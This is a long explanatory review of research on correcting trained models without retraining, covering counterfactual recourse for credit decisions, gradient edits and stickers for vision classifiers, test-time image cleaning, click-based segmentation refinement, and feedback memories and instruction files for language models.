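| | Mortgages | Theorems | Drawings |
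|---|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 1,000 | 800 | 4,096 |
| Input features | 21 | 51 | 512 |
| Test accuracy | 80% | 79% | 99.5% |
| Rejected inputs corrected | 85 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Average time per input | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Typical size of a correction | Debt-to-income ratio 19.5 points lower | 25% more one-part clauses | Two added lines |

The remaining inputs may still have corrections. In some cases the program found one and discarded it as unstable, and in others the second step never found a starting point. The program verifies every region it returns but can't guarantee that the region is the nearest one. Searching further is slow. For one mortgage application, raising the limit from 100 to 2,000 regions made the final range almost nine times larger but increased the running time from 2 minutes to 28.

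The easiest mortgage correction lowered the loan-to-value ratio by only 0.0076. The hardest usually required a credit score about 100 points higher, which few applicants could manage. Another tended to raise the interest rate, so an applicant who followed it would pay more to look safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network learned this pattern from the years around the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders approved loans at irrationally low rates and many borrowers later defaulted.

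Reversing the mortgage network's decision is also little evidence of whether that decision was right. Its developers made it cautious, so it caught 90% of defaults, but only about 6% of the applicants it predicted would default did so. Most of the 85 successful corrections therefore probably went to people who would have repaid anyway, and who would have had to change their finances only to reverse the network's decision. A less cautious threshold would have helped far more of them, though the lender would have had to accept more defaults.

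### Rules that rewrite the request

All of these methods work on one case at a time. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer of editable rules, placed in front of an unchanged model, that lets an operator correct many future cases without retraining.

Suppose a bank used to approve applicants over 30 who had an income above 50,000 and a master's degree, and has now lowered the age limit to 26. A model trained on past decisions will keep rejecting some people aged 27 to 30. The system shows the user an approximate rule for the model's behaviour, written as conditions joined by "and". The user changes "age > 30" to "age > 26", and the system stores both versions. When a 28-year-old with the right income and degree applies, she meets the new rule but not the old one. If the model rejects her application, the system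 changes her age to 31, just above the old limit, and runs the model again.

The user could instead add a filter that approves everyone who meets the new rule, but the filter would ignore fields that the rule doesn't mention. The model still uses those fields when it processes the rewritten request, so it can refuse an applicant for another reason. Daly and colleagues call rewriting the request a soft constraint. For cases such as legal requirements, they offer a hard constraint, which returns the answer in the user's rule regardless of the model's output. A hard constraint changes the output directly, so it works even if the model's weights would cancel an edit to the input.

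They tested both versions on four public datasets: tic-tac-toe positions, bank marketing, breast cancer and banknotes. The model was a logistic regression, and a program simulated the user by correcting the model's rules with rules learned from the whole dataset. In the first experiment, they retrained the model each time another fifth of the data arrived. Between retraining runs, the soft constraint improved on the model alone and usually did better than the hard one. Tic-tac-toe was the exception, because a few exact rules decide the game.

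In the second experiment, the model used with the rules was trained only on the first fifth of the data. A retrained model immediately overtook it on tic-tac-toe, but on banknotes the frozen model with rules did only slightly worse. The third experiment started with models trained on only 2% of the data and compared the rules with active learning, in which a person labels the cases where the model's predictions are least certain and developers then retrain it. Active learning soon overtook the soft constraint, which rewrites the model's inputs, but the hard constraint, which overrules the model, quickly beat active learning.

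The simulated user's rules came from the complete dataset, including the cases later used for testing. A real policy expert wouldn't have that knowledge, so the task was easier than it would be in practice. Still, unlike a single edit, one rule covers every later applicant whose age falls between the two limits. The rule works by giving the model a false age. Daly and colleagues' system reports this change along with the answer, and an operator needs that report to keep the false age out of the applicant's file.

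### Correcting a false record

The applicant has no access to a rule layer, and her options depend on whether the refusal rests on a mistake. Wachter and colleagues consider checking for mistakes an important use of counterfactuals. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, she knows which entry to check first. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving her several counterfactuals, because a single one may point to a field that is correct and unchangeable while the false entry is elsewhere.

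In the European Union, Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed. Inaccuracies were harder to find before there was a recognised right to an explanation of a decision. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues did not think the GDPR contained a binding one, but the Court of Justice found in February 2025 that it did, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which concerned a customer who was refused a telephone contract.

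Article 16 covers only the record. If the model's weights cancel out the effect of the corrected entry, the bank has still complied with the article and the refusal stands. It also does not help someone whose data are accurate but unfavourable.

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must tell them the principal reason. Ustun and colleagues point out that the person may not be able to act on this reason, and propose adding a list of changes that would lead to approval. Lenders may object that enough of these lists would let outsiders reconstruct the model. In Germany, a crowdsourced project has tried to reconstruct how Schufa, a credit bureau, calculates its credit score.

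### Improving one's situation and gaming the score

The standard counterfactual calculation assumes that changing one input leaves the others as they are. This is true when a clerk corrects a false entry or an applicant lies on the form. The calculation fits least well when an applicant honestly improves her situation, because changing one thing in real life usually changes others.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender that approves a loan when salary + 5 × bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which makes $200,000. Under the standard advice, which changes one field at a time, she needs a salary of $100,000, a rise of 33%, or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. If her salary rises by $10,000, her balance rises by $3,000, which adds 10,000 + 5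 × 3,000 = $25,000 to the total. A salary rise of about 13% is therefore enough, less than half the rise in the standard advice.

Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that fails. In their second example, the advice is to plant rice at a higher altitude to increase the yield. Temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the predicted yield may not change at all after the move. This can happen even if the weights don't offset each other, because moving higher also changes the temperature, much as lowering a loan amount also changes the instalment.

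Karimi and colleagues prove that acting only on the fields in the nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to work, in general, only if none of those fields affects another. They propose searching instead for the set of actions that takes the least effort, and calculating how each action changes all the fields before running the classifier. This requires a full causal model, which specifies what affects what and by how much. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, notes that such a model is often unavailable and that without it nobody can guarantee that the actions will work. A later method requires only knowing which fields affect which, but it guarantees success only with high probability. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left out causal models because they are hard to build and even harder to explain to a layperson. Leaving them out does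 no harm when checking a record, but a bank that presents the result as advice needs to know how the fields affect one another.

A lender also has to decide which fields an applicant can honestly improve. In one of Ustun and colleagues' audits, on German credit data, the recommended changes for a loan applicant include getting a telephone. Having a phone may once have been a sign of a settled life, but buying one does not make anyone better at repaying. They suggest running the audit twice to measure the incentive to game the model. The first run permits changes only to fields that cause creditworthiness, such as income, and the second also permits changes to fields that are easy to manipulate, such as a social media presence. If decisions are much easier to reverse in the second run, applicants have an incentive to game the model. The lender can then drop the easily manipulated fields, although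 the model may lose some accuracy.

### When the lender retrains the model

An applicant may need months to save money or pay off a debt, and the lender may have a new model by then. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained a model on credit, criminal justice or education data and computed a reversing change for each person it refused. They then trained a second model in the same way on data that came from a later time or a different place, or that had been corrected, and counted how many of the changes the second model rejected. Each kind of difference could invalidate changes that had worked on the first model, including those found by causal methods.

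The smallest changes are the most vulnerable to later shifts in the model. A search for the smallest change stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, so a small shift can put the applicant back on the wrong side. In the loan network, an income of 2.5 gives a score of exactly 2, so the applicant fails if the lender raises the threshold to 2.1. Rawal and colleagues prove that smaller changes are more likely to fail on average, provided the model shifts randomly without favouring either direction.

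For a linear model whose boundary moves by a distance δ against the applicant, they derive a failure probability of

1 − e^(−ρδ)

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the search overshoots the old boundary. If the boundary moves by just that distance, 63% of the changes fail. The formula assumes that the search is equally likely to stop at every step after crossing. A perfect search never overshoots, and then any move against the applicant is enough.

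An input change that reverses a model's decision can fail once the model is retrained, even if the training data is nearly the same. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites experiments in which such changes failed after developers retrained a model from different random starting weights or left out a single record. The old and new models may be equally good, so an applicant can lose her approval for a reason unrelated to her or the economy.

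*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, a method that looks for input changes that still reverse the decision after the model is updated. Methods of this type let the model's weights vary within a chosen range and pick the input change that works best under the least favorable weights in that range. Zhang and colleagues' stable corrections give some of the same protection because they keep a distance from the decision boundary, though their purpose was to allow for imprecision in how applicants carry out the change.

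This protection can require a larger change from the applicant, because the change must satisfy a whole range of models instead of only today's. The lender could take on the burden instead by judging her second application with the old model, but it would then have to approve some people who are bad risks according to its newer data.

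## Can altering an image correct a vision model?

A changed decision is poor evidence that editing an image corrected the model's mistake. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, three per pixel, and someone who can edit all of them can change nearly any classifier's decision while the picture looks the same to a person.

### Following the gradient

The search works much as it does for a loan application. A program computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to every colour value, then shifts each value a little in the direction that reduces the error. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Amicable Aid*, write this step as

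$\delta = -\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y, \theta))$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y$ is the correct class and $J$ is the error, which is small when the model gives $y$ a high probability. The sign determines whether each value in the image goes up or down, and $\epsilon$ limits how far. In the experiments, the program took 100 small steps of this kind.

Tiny shifts in an image's values are enough to change a classifier's decision because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 150,528 values by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results. Shifting every value by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.004, because the effects mostly cancel. If each shift follows the sign of its weight, the effects all add together and the score rises by 1.5.

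The formula requires the correct class, $y$, and anyone who already knows it doesn't need the classifier for that picture. With a wrong class as $y$, the same steps lead to that class. Without the minus sign, the steps increase the error and produce an adversarial example. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) puts the success rate of adversarial examples near 100%, even against state-of-the-art networks.

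Only someone who knows what an image shows can tell whether an edit has corrected the model's decision or misled the model, just as judging an edited loan application requires knowing the applicant's true circumstances. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes this requirement in its definition of an adversarial example, which uses a "ground-truth classifier" to represent human judgement.

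Kim and colleagues tested their method on three networks with photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark. The networks classified 72% to 76% of the originals correctly and 100% of the edited versions. The researchers then allowed changes so large that a person could no longer recognise the content. The networks still gave 78%, 88% and 92% of these images the correct label for the original photograph, and each scored higher than it had on the unedited photographs. These figures measure how well a program can edit an image so that a network gives it a chosen label, which is different from how well the network recognises what the image shows.

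An edit is easier to inspect if the classifier is robust, meaning that developers have trained it to withstand attacks. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), an ordinary classifier's gradients can take almost any form without affecting its accuracy, whereas following a robust classifier's gradient tends to add visible features of the chosen class. A person can then see what the edit added, but the same method will add features of a wrong class if someone chooses one.

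A single edit that helped many pictures could be applied to the next one without knowing what it shows. Kim and colleagues looked for such an edit and found the task hard, because the edit has to bring every image into its correct class, while a harmful edit only has to push each image out of its class. They had more success after training the network on specially altered images, but this also changes the model. They tested each edit only on the images they had used to find it.

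### Objects designed for a model

Sometimes a person knows the right answer in advance because they own the object. A drone operator, for example, knows which surface is the landing pad and can repaint it. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed stickers and surface textures that make objects easier for an existing network to recognise. They note that someone who controlled every pixel could encode the label in the image. Their method therefore edits only the object and does not control the weather, background or camera.

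To make a sticker for the class "tiger", the program pastes an initial version onto training photographs of tigers at random positions and angles. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the sticker's pixels and adjusts them to lower the error, while the network's weights stay fixed. A sticker covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points on photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise and blur. Neither the sticker nor the network had been prepared for this damage.

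Part of that gain comes from knowing the correct label, since the researchers put the tiger sticker only on tigers. The same is true of their test with real objects, for which they printed stickers on an inkjet printer and photographed the objects from various angles with a phone. A network's accuracy on the photographs rose from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car, from 67% to 83% for a model plane, from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and from 22% to 44% for an eggnog carton.

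Such a sticker adds true information only if it is on the right object. The racing-car sticker would probably make the network report a racing car if it were taped to the coffee pot, since attackers use the same technique to make stickers that cause misclassification. The method suits a landing pad or a factory, where the owner controls which objects carry the stickers. It also needs gradients from the network or a close substitute, which the buyer of a finished system may not have.

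*Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* (2021) defines an assistive image as one that the classifier gives the same correct label as before the image was altered, but with higher confidence, so an assistive image never corrects a wrong decision.

### Cleaning an image without knowing the answer

Blur, fog and camera noise make pictures unlike a classifier's training photographs, and its accuracy drops. Test-time adaptation means adjusting to such a shift while the system is in use, usually without labels. Most methods update the model's weights. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, leave the classifier frozen and clean the picture instead. Their method, DDA, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn random noise into pictures. They train it on the same photographs as the classifier. For each new picture, DDA does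 the following:

1. It adds a set amount of random noise, which covers part of the damage.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps, which yields a picture more like the training photographs.
3. At each step, the program compares a coarse version of the result with a coarse version of the original and reduces the difference, so that the object keeps its shape.
4. The classifier processes both the original and the cleaned picture, and the program averages the two sets of probabilities.

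Gao and colleagues compared DDA with two methods that change weights. MEMO makes altered copies of one picture, adjusts the weights to make the predictions for the copies less uncertain, and then restores the old weights. Tent also reduces uncertainty, but it works on batches of pictures and keeps its changes. They tested the methods on the most severe level of ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three classifiers when each kind of damage is tested separately.

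| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.7 | 33.1 | 39.3 |
| DDA (cleans the image) | 29.7 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| MEMO (changes weights, then resets) | 24.7 | 29.5 | 37.8 |
| Tent, batches of 64, classes shuffled | 37.8 | 50.6 | 54.3 |
| Tent, batches of 64, sorted by class | 10.4 | 7.6 | 30.5 |
| Tent, one image at a time, shuffled | 11.4 | 25.6 | 35.6 |

In these tests, Tent, which changes the model's weights, works best when images arrive in large batches with the classes well mixed. When images arrive sorted by class or one at a time, it does worse than no adaptation. A camera that films the same product on a production line for hours would supply sorted images. DDA treats each image separately, so their order makes no difference. When the researchers also mixed all 15 kinds of damage in shuffled batches of 64, Tent's accuracy fell to 6.5% on ResNet-50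 and 36.9% on Swin-T. On ConvNeXt-T, it still beat DDA, by 47.4% to 44.2%.

DDA's gains come partly from averaging the classifier's predictions on the damaged and cleaned pictures. ConvNeXt-B, a larger network, classified 45.6% of the damaged pictures correctly but only 42.8% of the cleaned ones. Averaging the two predictions raised its accuracy to 49.4%. The diffusion model removes fine-grained damage such as noise well, but it fails on fog and sometimes adds false details. On a second benchmark with different kinds of damage, DDA improved ResNet-50's accuracy but slightly reduced that of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T.

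DDA was also slow, taking 13.5 seconds per picture compared with 0.7 for MEMO. A faster way of running the diffusion model cut this to 2.4 seconds, but ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 27.0%. DDA has to repeat all of its computation for every picture, whereas Tent builds on its earlier updates.

Later researchers have tried to combine the two approaches or to reduce the computation that cleaning requires. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Everything to the Synthetic*, argue that cleaned pictures still differ from the photographs the classifier learned from, so the team also adapts the classifier to the diffusion model's pictures. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Decorruptor-CM, which needs fewer denoising steps, and Purge-Gate, which deletes the parts of an input that the shift has affected most.

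*SteeringTTA* (2025) describes a choice between weight updates, which can make a model collapse, and input-only methods, which may not directly optimise accuracy. Its own method calculates a reward from the classifier's output and steers the cleaning of the image towards a higher reward. This gives the cleaning a target without a label, but when the classifier is confidently wrong, the reward may reinforce the error.

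Cleaning can also make a classifier misclassify pictures it would otherwise have gotten right. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) warns of this for pictures unlike the training data. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, reports that diffusion cleaners shrink a picture to 256 by 256 pixels or cut it into tiles. Shrinking may make small print unreadable, even when a dog in a photograph would still be recognizable.

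### Correcting a mask with clicks

A segmentation network marks which pixels belong to an object, and the marked area is called a mask. In interactive segmentation, a person corrects the mask by clicking on mistakes. A positive click marks a pixel as part of the object, and a negative click marks it as background. Because the user supplies the right answer for only a few pixels and researchers judge the whole mask, a better mask is evidence of a correction, unlike a classifier's changed label.

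The network usually receives the clicks as an extra input, encoded as maps of each pixel's distance from them. Sofiiuk, Petrov and colleagues (2020), in *f-BRS*, found that these clicks often have too little effect. They attribute this to training, in which the clicks always agree with what the image already shows, so the network can learn to give them little weight. On the SBD dataset, their network's masks for 1,114 of 6,671 objects had still not reached 90% overlap with the correct mask after 100 clicks each.

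The backpropagating refinement scheme (BRS), which Jang and Kim (2019), in *Interactive Image Segmentation via Backpropagating Refinement Scheme*, introduced, edits the maps until the mask agrees with the clicks. It minimises

$\lambda\|\Delta x\|_2 + \sum_i (f(x+\Delta x)_i - l_i)^2$

where $\Delta x$ is the edit, $f(x+\Delta x)_i$ is the network's output at the i-th clicked pixel, and $l_i$ is 1 for object and 0 for background. As in the search for loan edits, one term keeps the edit small and the other penalises a wrong output, which here means disagreement with the user's clicks.

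Sofiiuk and colleagues developed a faster variant, f-BRS, which rescales and shifts activations in a late layer, so the program doesn't have to compute gradients through the whole network. f-BRS reduced the 1,114 failures to 265. They also compared several places to make the correction in one network, using two smaller datasets.

| What the program adjusts | Clicks per object, Berkeley | Clicks per object, DAVIS | Seconds per click, Berkeley |
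|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.18 | 8.18 | 0.09 |
| Image | 4.08 | 7.58 | 1.12 |
| Interaction maps (BRS) | 4.17 | 7.93 | 0.67 |
| Activations (f-BRS) | 4.34 | 7.81 | 0.13 |

*Continuous Adaptation for Interactive Object Segmentation by Learning from Corrections* (Kontogianni, Gygli and colleagues, 2019) uses the user's clicks as training examples to change the network's weights. The program takes a few training steps to reduce the error at the clicked pixels. To limit side effects, it penalizes departures from the initial mask and changes to the weights that matter most to the network's predictions. In single-image adaptation, the program discards the new weights once the user has finished an object. In sequence adaptation, it updates the weights once after each image and keeps them for the next.

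On ordinary photographs, BRS and weight adaptation gave similar results. The average number of clicks on Berkeley was 5.08 for BRS, 4.57 for f-BRS and 4.94 for weight adaptation. On GrabCut, another standard dataset, the averages were 3.60, 2.72 and 3.07. These systems used different networks, so comparing each method with its own unrefined network is fairer. Editing the maps reduced the Berkeley average by 1.0 click in Sofiiuk and colleagues' tests, and changing the weights reduced it by 0.5 in Kontogianni and colleagues' tests.

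Changing the weights helped far more when the images were of a new kind. A frozen network trained on consumer photographs needed 13.3 clicks to outline the optic disc in a retinal image. Single-image adaptation reduced this to 11.4, sequence adaptation to 3.6, and both together to 3.1. For roofs in aerial photographs, single-image adaptation reduced the clicks from 8.9 to 6.3, and sequence adaptation reduced them to 3.6. Much of the benefit therefore came from carrying corrections over to later images, whereas BRS computes its edit for one image at a time. Kontogianni and colleagues did not test BRS on these images, so how much it would help there is unknown.

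*Generalizing Interactive Backpropagating Refinement for Dense Prediction* (2021) argues that fine-tuning the whole model is inefficient and destroys knowledge from its original training. Kontogianni and colleagues' penalties are meant to prevent that loss. Their three recommended training steps took 0.5 seconds, close to the 0.67 seconds for BRS, though they used a more powerful graphics card. Both teams simulated the user with a program that clicked in the middle of the largest error. Real users may click less precisely.

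Researchers were still developing the weight-changing approach in 2025. *DC-TTA* (2025) applies test-time adaptation to Segment Anything (SAM), a general segmentation model that takes the clicks and the previous mask as input. For medical images, *You Point, I Learn* (2025) updates the weights after each click and again when the user has finished an image. A misplaced click spoils one mask with BRS, but if the program keeps these weight updates, the network also trains on the mistake and may repeat it on the next patient's scan.

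## Can written instructions and stored feedback correct a language model?

A user can correct a language model in ordinary sentences, without a search program or access to gradients. If a chatbot misreads a question, the user explains what she meant, and the explanation becomes part of the next prompt. The weights don't change, so the correction works only while its text is in the prompt. To make it last, someone has to store the text and add it to the prompt whenever it applies.

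### Correcting the model's reading of a question

An early system of this kind came from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*. It used GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights. Asked which word is similar to "good", GPT-3 answered that the homophone of "good" is "wood". A homophone is a word that sounds the same (these two only rhyme), but the user wanted a synonym, a word with a similar meaning. MemPrompt deals with the mistake as follows:

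1. The prompt contains a few worked examples in which each answer begins by stating the task. GPT-3 copies the pattern, so its answer begins with "the homophone of good is".
2. The user sees that this is the wrong task and replies that "similar to" means "with similar meaning".
3. The system stores the question and the reply as a pair.
4. When someone later asks which word is similar to "surprised", the system searches the store for a similar question. If the closest match is similar enough, it adds the stored reply to the new prompt.
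5. GPT-3 processes the question and the reply together and answers that the synonym of "surprised" is "amazed". Some of the worked examples in the prompt contain clarifications too, which show the model how to use one.

A user can correct GPT-3 without knowing the right answer, because GPT-3 outputs a description of the task along with its answer. Someone who asks for a synonym of an unfamiliar word can't judge the answer, but she can see from the description that GPT-3 treated the request as one for a homophone. Gradient edits to an image, by contrast, require knowing the correct class in advance. The task description can mislead the user, because it may be wrong when the answer is correct, or the reverse, though Madaan and colleagues found this rare in their tests.

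The system was tested on four tasks. In the first, GPT-3 had to give synonyms, antonyms, homophones, definitions or example sentences in response to requests whose wording varied and was often ambiguous. In the second, it had to unscramble words. In the other two, it judged whether everyday behaviour was acceptable, and the feedback either named a moral category, such as harm or loyalty, or stated a short principle. A program simulated the user. When GPT-3 made a mistake, the program supplied the correct description from the dataset, but only with a set probability, because real users leave many errors uncorrected.

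| Task | No memory | Recent feedback added to every prompt | MemPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relations | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Unscrambling words | 77% | 91% | 90% |
| Moral judgement, category as feedback | 48.3% | not tested | 60.0% |
| Moral judgement, principle as feedback | 34.4% | not tested | 45.2% |

For the two word tasks, the figures show how often GPT-3 stated the right task. When it did, its answer was almost always right too. Adding all the recent feedback to every prompt worked equally well for unscrambling, but it cost about three times as much, and the prompt could not exceed GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens.

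The gain on word relations is so large because one sentence clarifying an ambiguous phrase helps with every later question that uses the phrase. Moral questions are harder to match with stored feedback. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party are described in almost entirely different words, yet both are cases of lying to authority. Accuracy on the last task was only 38.5% with a standard search for similar sentences. It rose to 45.2% after the researchers trained a second model to guess what feedback a question needed, then searched the store for that feedback.

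Some retrieved feedback still did harm. One person wrote that he had looked up an ex-girlfriend online and felt great because she was less pretty than before. The system retrieved a note about looking at someone's social media, and GPT-3 approved of his behaviour. The correct label in the dataset was "bad", because he was judging her by her looks. Irrelevant notes like this accounted for 18% of the misunderstandings sampled on that task. In another 50%, the model had focused on an unimportant detail.

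The simulated user was always right and well-meaning. If many people share one store, one person's mistaken or malicious correction reaches the others. Madaan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They expect the store to bridge the weeks or months between training runs, not to replace retraining, and its contents can then help train the next version.

### Repairing the output with stored advice

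Largely the same group also built FBNet, described in *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021). Its frozen model, proScript, writes step-by-step plans for everyday goals. In one example, proScript's plan for seeing an alligator allows a person to drive to the zoo before getting into the car. The user responds with the general advice that a person should get into a car before driving. A second model, the corrector, turns the advice into a specific change to the plan, and the system stores the advice for later plans with similar faults.

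FBNet corrects proScript's output rather than its input, because the advice never reaches proScript. A developer also has to train FBNet's corrector. Tandon and colleagues trained theirs on 843 examples collected from paid online workers.

When the corrector received advice written for the plan it was correcting, it produced exactly the expected change in 38% of cases, compared with 3.5% for the same model trained without advice. Scores on looser measures, which give credit for similar wording, rose by roughly 30 points. Many of the apparent failures were good repairs in different words, and Tandon and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the changes were correct. With advice taken from an unrelated plan, exact matches fell to 3%, about the same as with no advice.

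Reusing old advice on new plans worked less well. The researchers altered 72 plans from the test set, for example by replacing a bus with a train or turning instructions for lifting blinds into instructions for opening an oven door. With advice retrieved from memory, exact matches rose from 6.9% to 16.7%, compared with 22.2% when the user supplied the right advice directly. The paper's abstract reports a smaller gain, of up to 7 points. Even these results came from a favourable test, since every altered plan had a closely related plan in the same stream of questions.

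Both systems are now outdated in accuracy, but *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, still describes stores of user feedback as a way to improve a model without retraining it. Commercial assistants use a simpler form. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep facts and preferences from earlier conversations, and *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such assistants usually place the whole list in the prompt at the start of each new conversation. This avoids searching for the right note, but the model then gets every note with every question.

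### Corrections in mid-conversation

Current models don't always fully apply a correction when the user first makes it, before it is stored. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant writes it for a board meeting, and the user then explains that it is for engineers who want to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board.

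Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks that began with an ambiguous request. They varied only the order in which the models received the information.

| Order of information | Success, Pro | Success, Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first, then clarification | 42.8% | 45.7% |

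The models did worst on coding tasks, succeeding in 24% of them compared with 69% of writing tasks, and traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as strong in code. A wrong assumption can determine how all the parts of a program fit together, but may affect only one paragraph of an essay. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction more often (93.5%) than they acted on it (86.4%), so an acknowledgment is weak evidence that the code has changed.

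In a small follow-up experiment, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the measured traces of the old interpretation disappeared. They warn against treating this instruction as a general solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the judge, and the experiments can't fully separate leftover assumptions from other effects of word order. Still, the table suggests that users can easily remedy the problem by starting a new conversation and putting the whole request, including the correction, into the first message.

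Starting a new chat doesn't help if the model has a fact wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had answered wrongly twice in a row. Asking again had fixed only three by the tenth turn, and a new chat fixed none. Stating the right answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. Correcting a factual error therefore requires someone who knows the right answer. MemPrompt's users didn't need to know it because GPT-3 had misinterpreted their requests.

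### Corrections that the assistant stores

A stored correction has to change the answers it concerns and no others, but it often leaves the relevant answers unchanged. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, planted 1,000 preferences in simulated conversations and gave 16 memory systems two tests for each. The first test asked for the preference directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). The second test gave the system a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy.

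Systems that could recall a preference regularly failed to act on it. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best of them, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, acted on 16.3% when it received the full past conversations. It acted on 54.6% when it used Mem0, a program that extracts short facts from conversations and stores those instead. The systems did worst on preferences about health and therapy, even though ignoring an allergy does more harm than ignoring a taste in films.

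Recall also depended on how the user had expressed the preference. Claude recalled 99.3% of the preferences that users stated outright, but 49.0% of those that only came up in passing, for instance in an email that the user wanted polished. A correction is therefore more likely to last if the user states it explicitly.

Old information can also remain in use after it has been replaced. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose circumstances changed over a week, a month or three months. In the three-month version, each user had about 2,000 conversations, and more than a third of the changes to memory updated or deleted an earlier entry. Memory programs earned points for using current information correctly and lost points for using outdated information. On the recall task, all six programs scored lower over three months than over one week. LangMem,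 for example, fell from 71 to 39 out of 100.

Uddin and colleagues then read 75 of the wrong answers. Of the 25 bad recommendations, 16 relied on a preference that the user had since changed. For example, one user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the program recommended a historical biography. In 18 of the 25 recall errors, the program had retrieved only some of the relevant entries. All six programs used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, so a stronger model might do better with the same memories. But newer models that received the conversations directly, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below 30 on recall even over a single week.

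If the assistant has stored a mistake in memory, correcting it in the chat may not be enough. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced how an error spreads from one turn to the next and found that most of its effect usually passed through the stored memory. Repairing the memory worked better than repairing only the affected questions and feedback, and repairing both removed nearly all of the error.

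Stored lessons can keep helping a model over repeated use. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) wrote down a lesson after repairing a mistake. Of the tasks it had repaired once, it solved 76.9% at the second encounter and 67.3% at both the second and the third. Without the lessons, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%. The agent wrote these lessons itself, so the experiment does not show how well a user's corrections would last.

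### Memories in the wrong place

Models also make the opposite mistake of applying a stored note where it doesn't belong. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of personalised assistants, gives the example of a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery. In one version of the test in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), people correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, while language models did so 6% to 38% of the time. More capable base models did worse, possibly because they attend more closely to everything in the prompt. If so, more capable models won't solve the problem by themselves.

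Pulipaka and colleagues measured two ways that stored memories can harm a model's answers. In the first, a memory from one area of life distorts an answer about another. In the second, a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user when it should give a neutral answer. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for the first and 97% for the second.

Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made other models fail. But the rates do show that nearly all the models have this weakness. The test also included questions for which the memories were useful, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by ignoring its memory. GPT-5.2 failed least often on the harmful cases, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of the helpful memories.

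### Standing instruction files

Programmers often correct coding agents in writing. If an agent keeps using the wrong test command, the programmer adds a line to a text file in the project, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the agent's software loads the file at the start of each session. The correction then applies for everyone who runs such an agent on the project.

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to measure how reliably it followed an unambiguous instruction to begin every new or changed function (a named block of code) with a particular comment. Without the instruction, the comment never appeared in 1,669 functions, so any compliance came from the configuration file.

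McMillan tested four of programmers' theories about how to write these files. There was no detectable effect from the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the position of the instruction, splitting the text over several files, or adding a second file that contradicted the instruction. The evidence is firmer for length and contradiction than for position and splitting.

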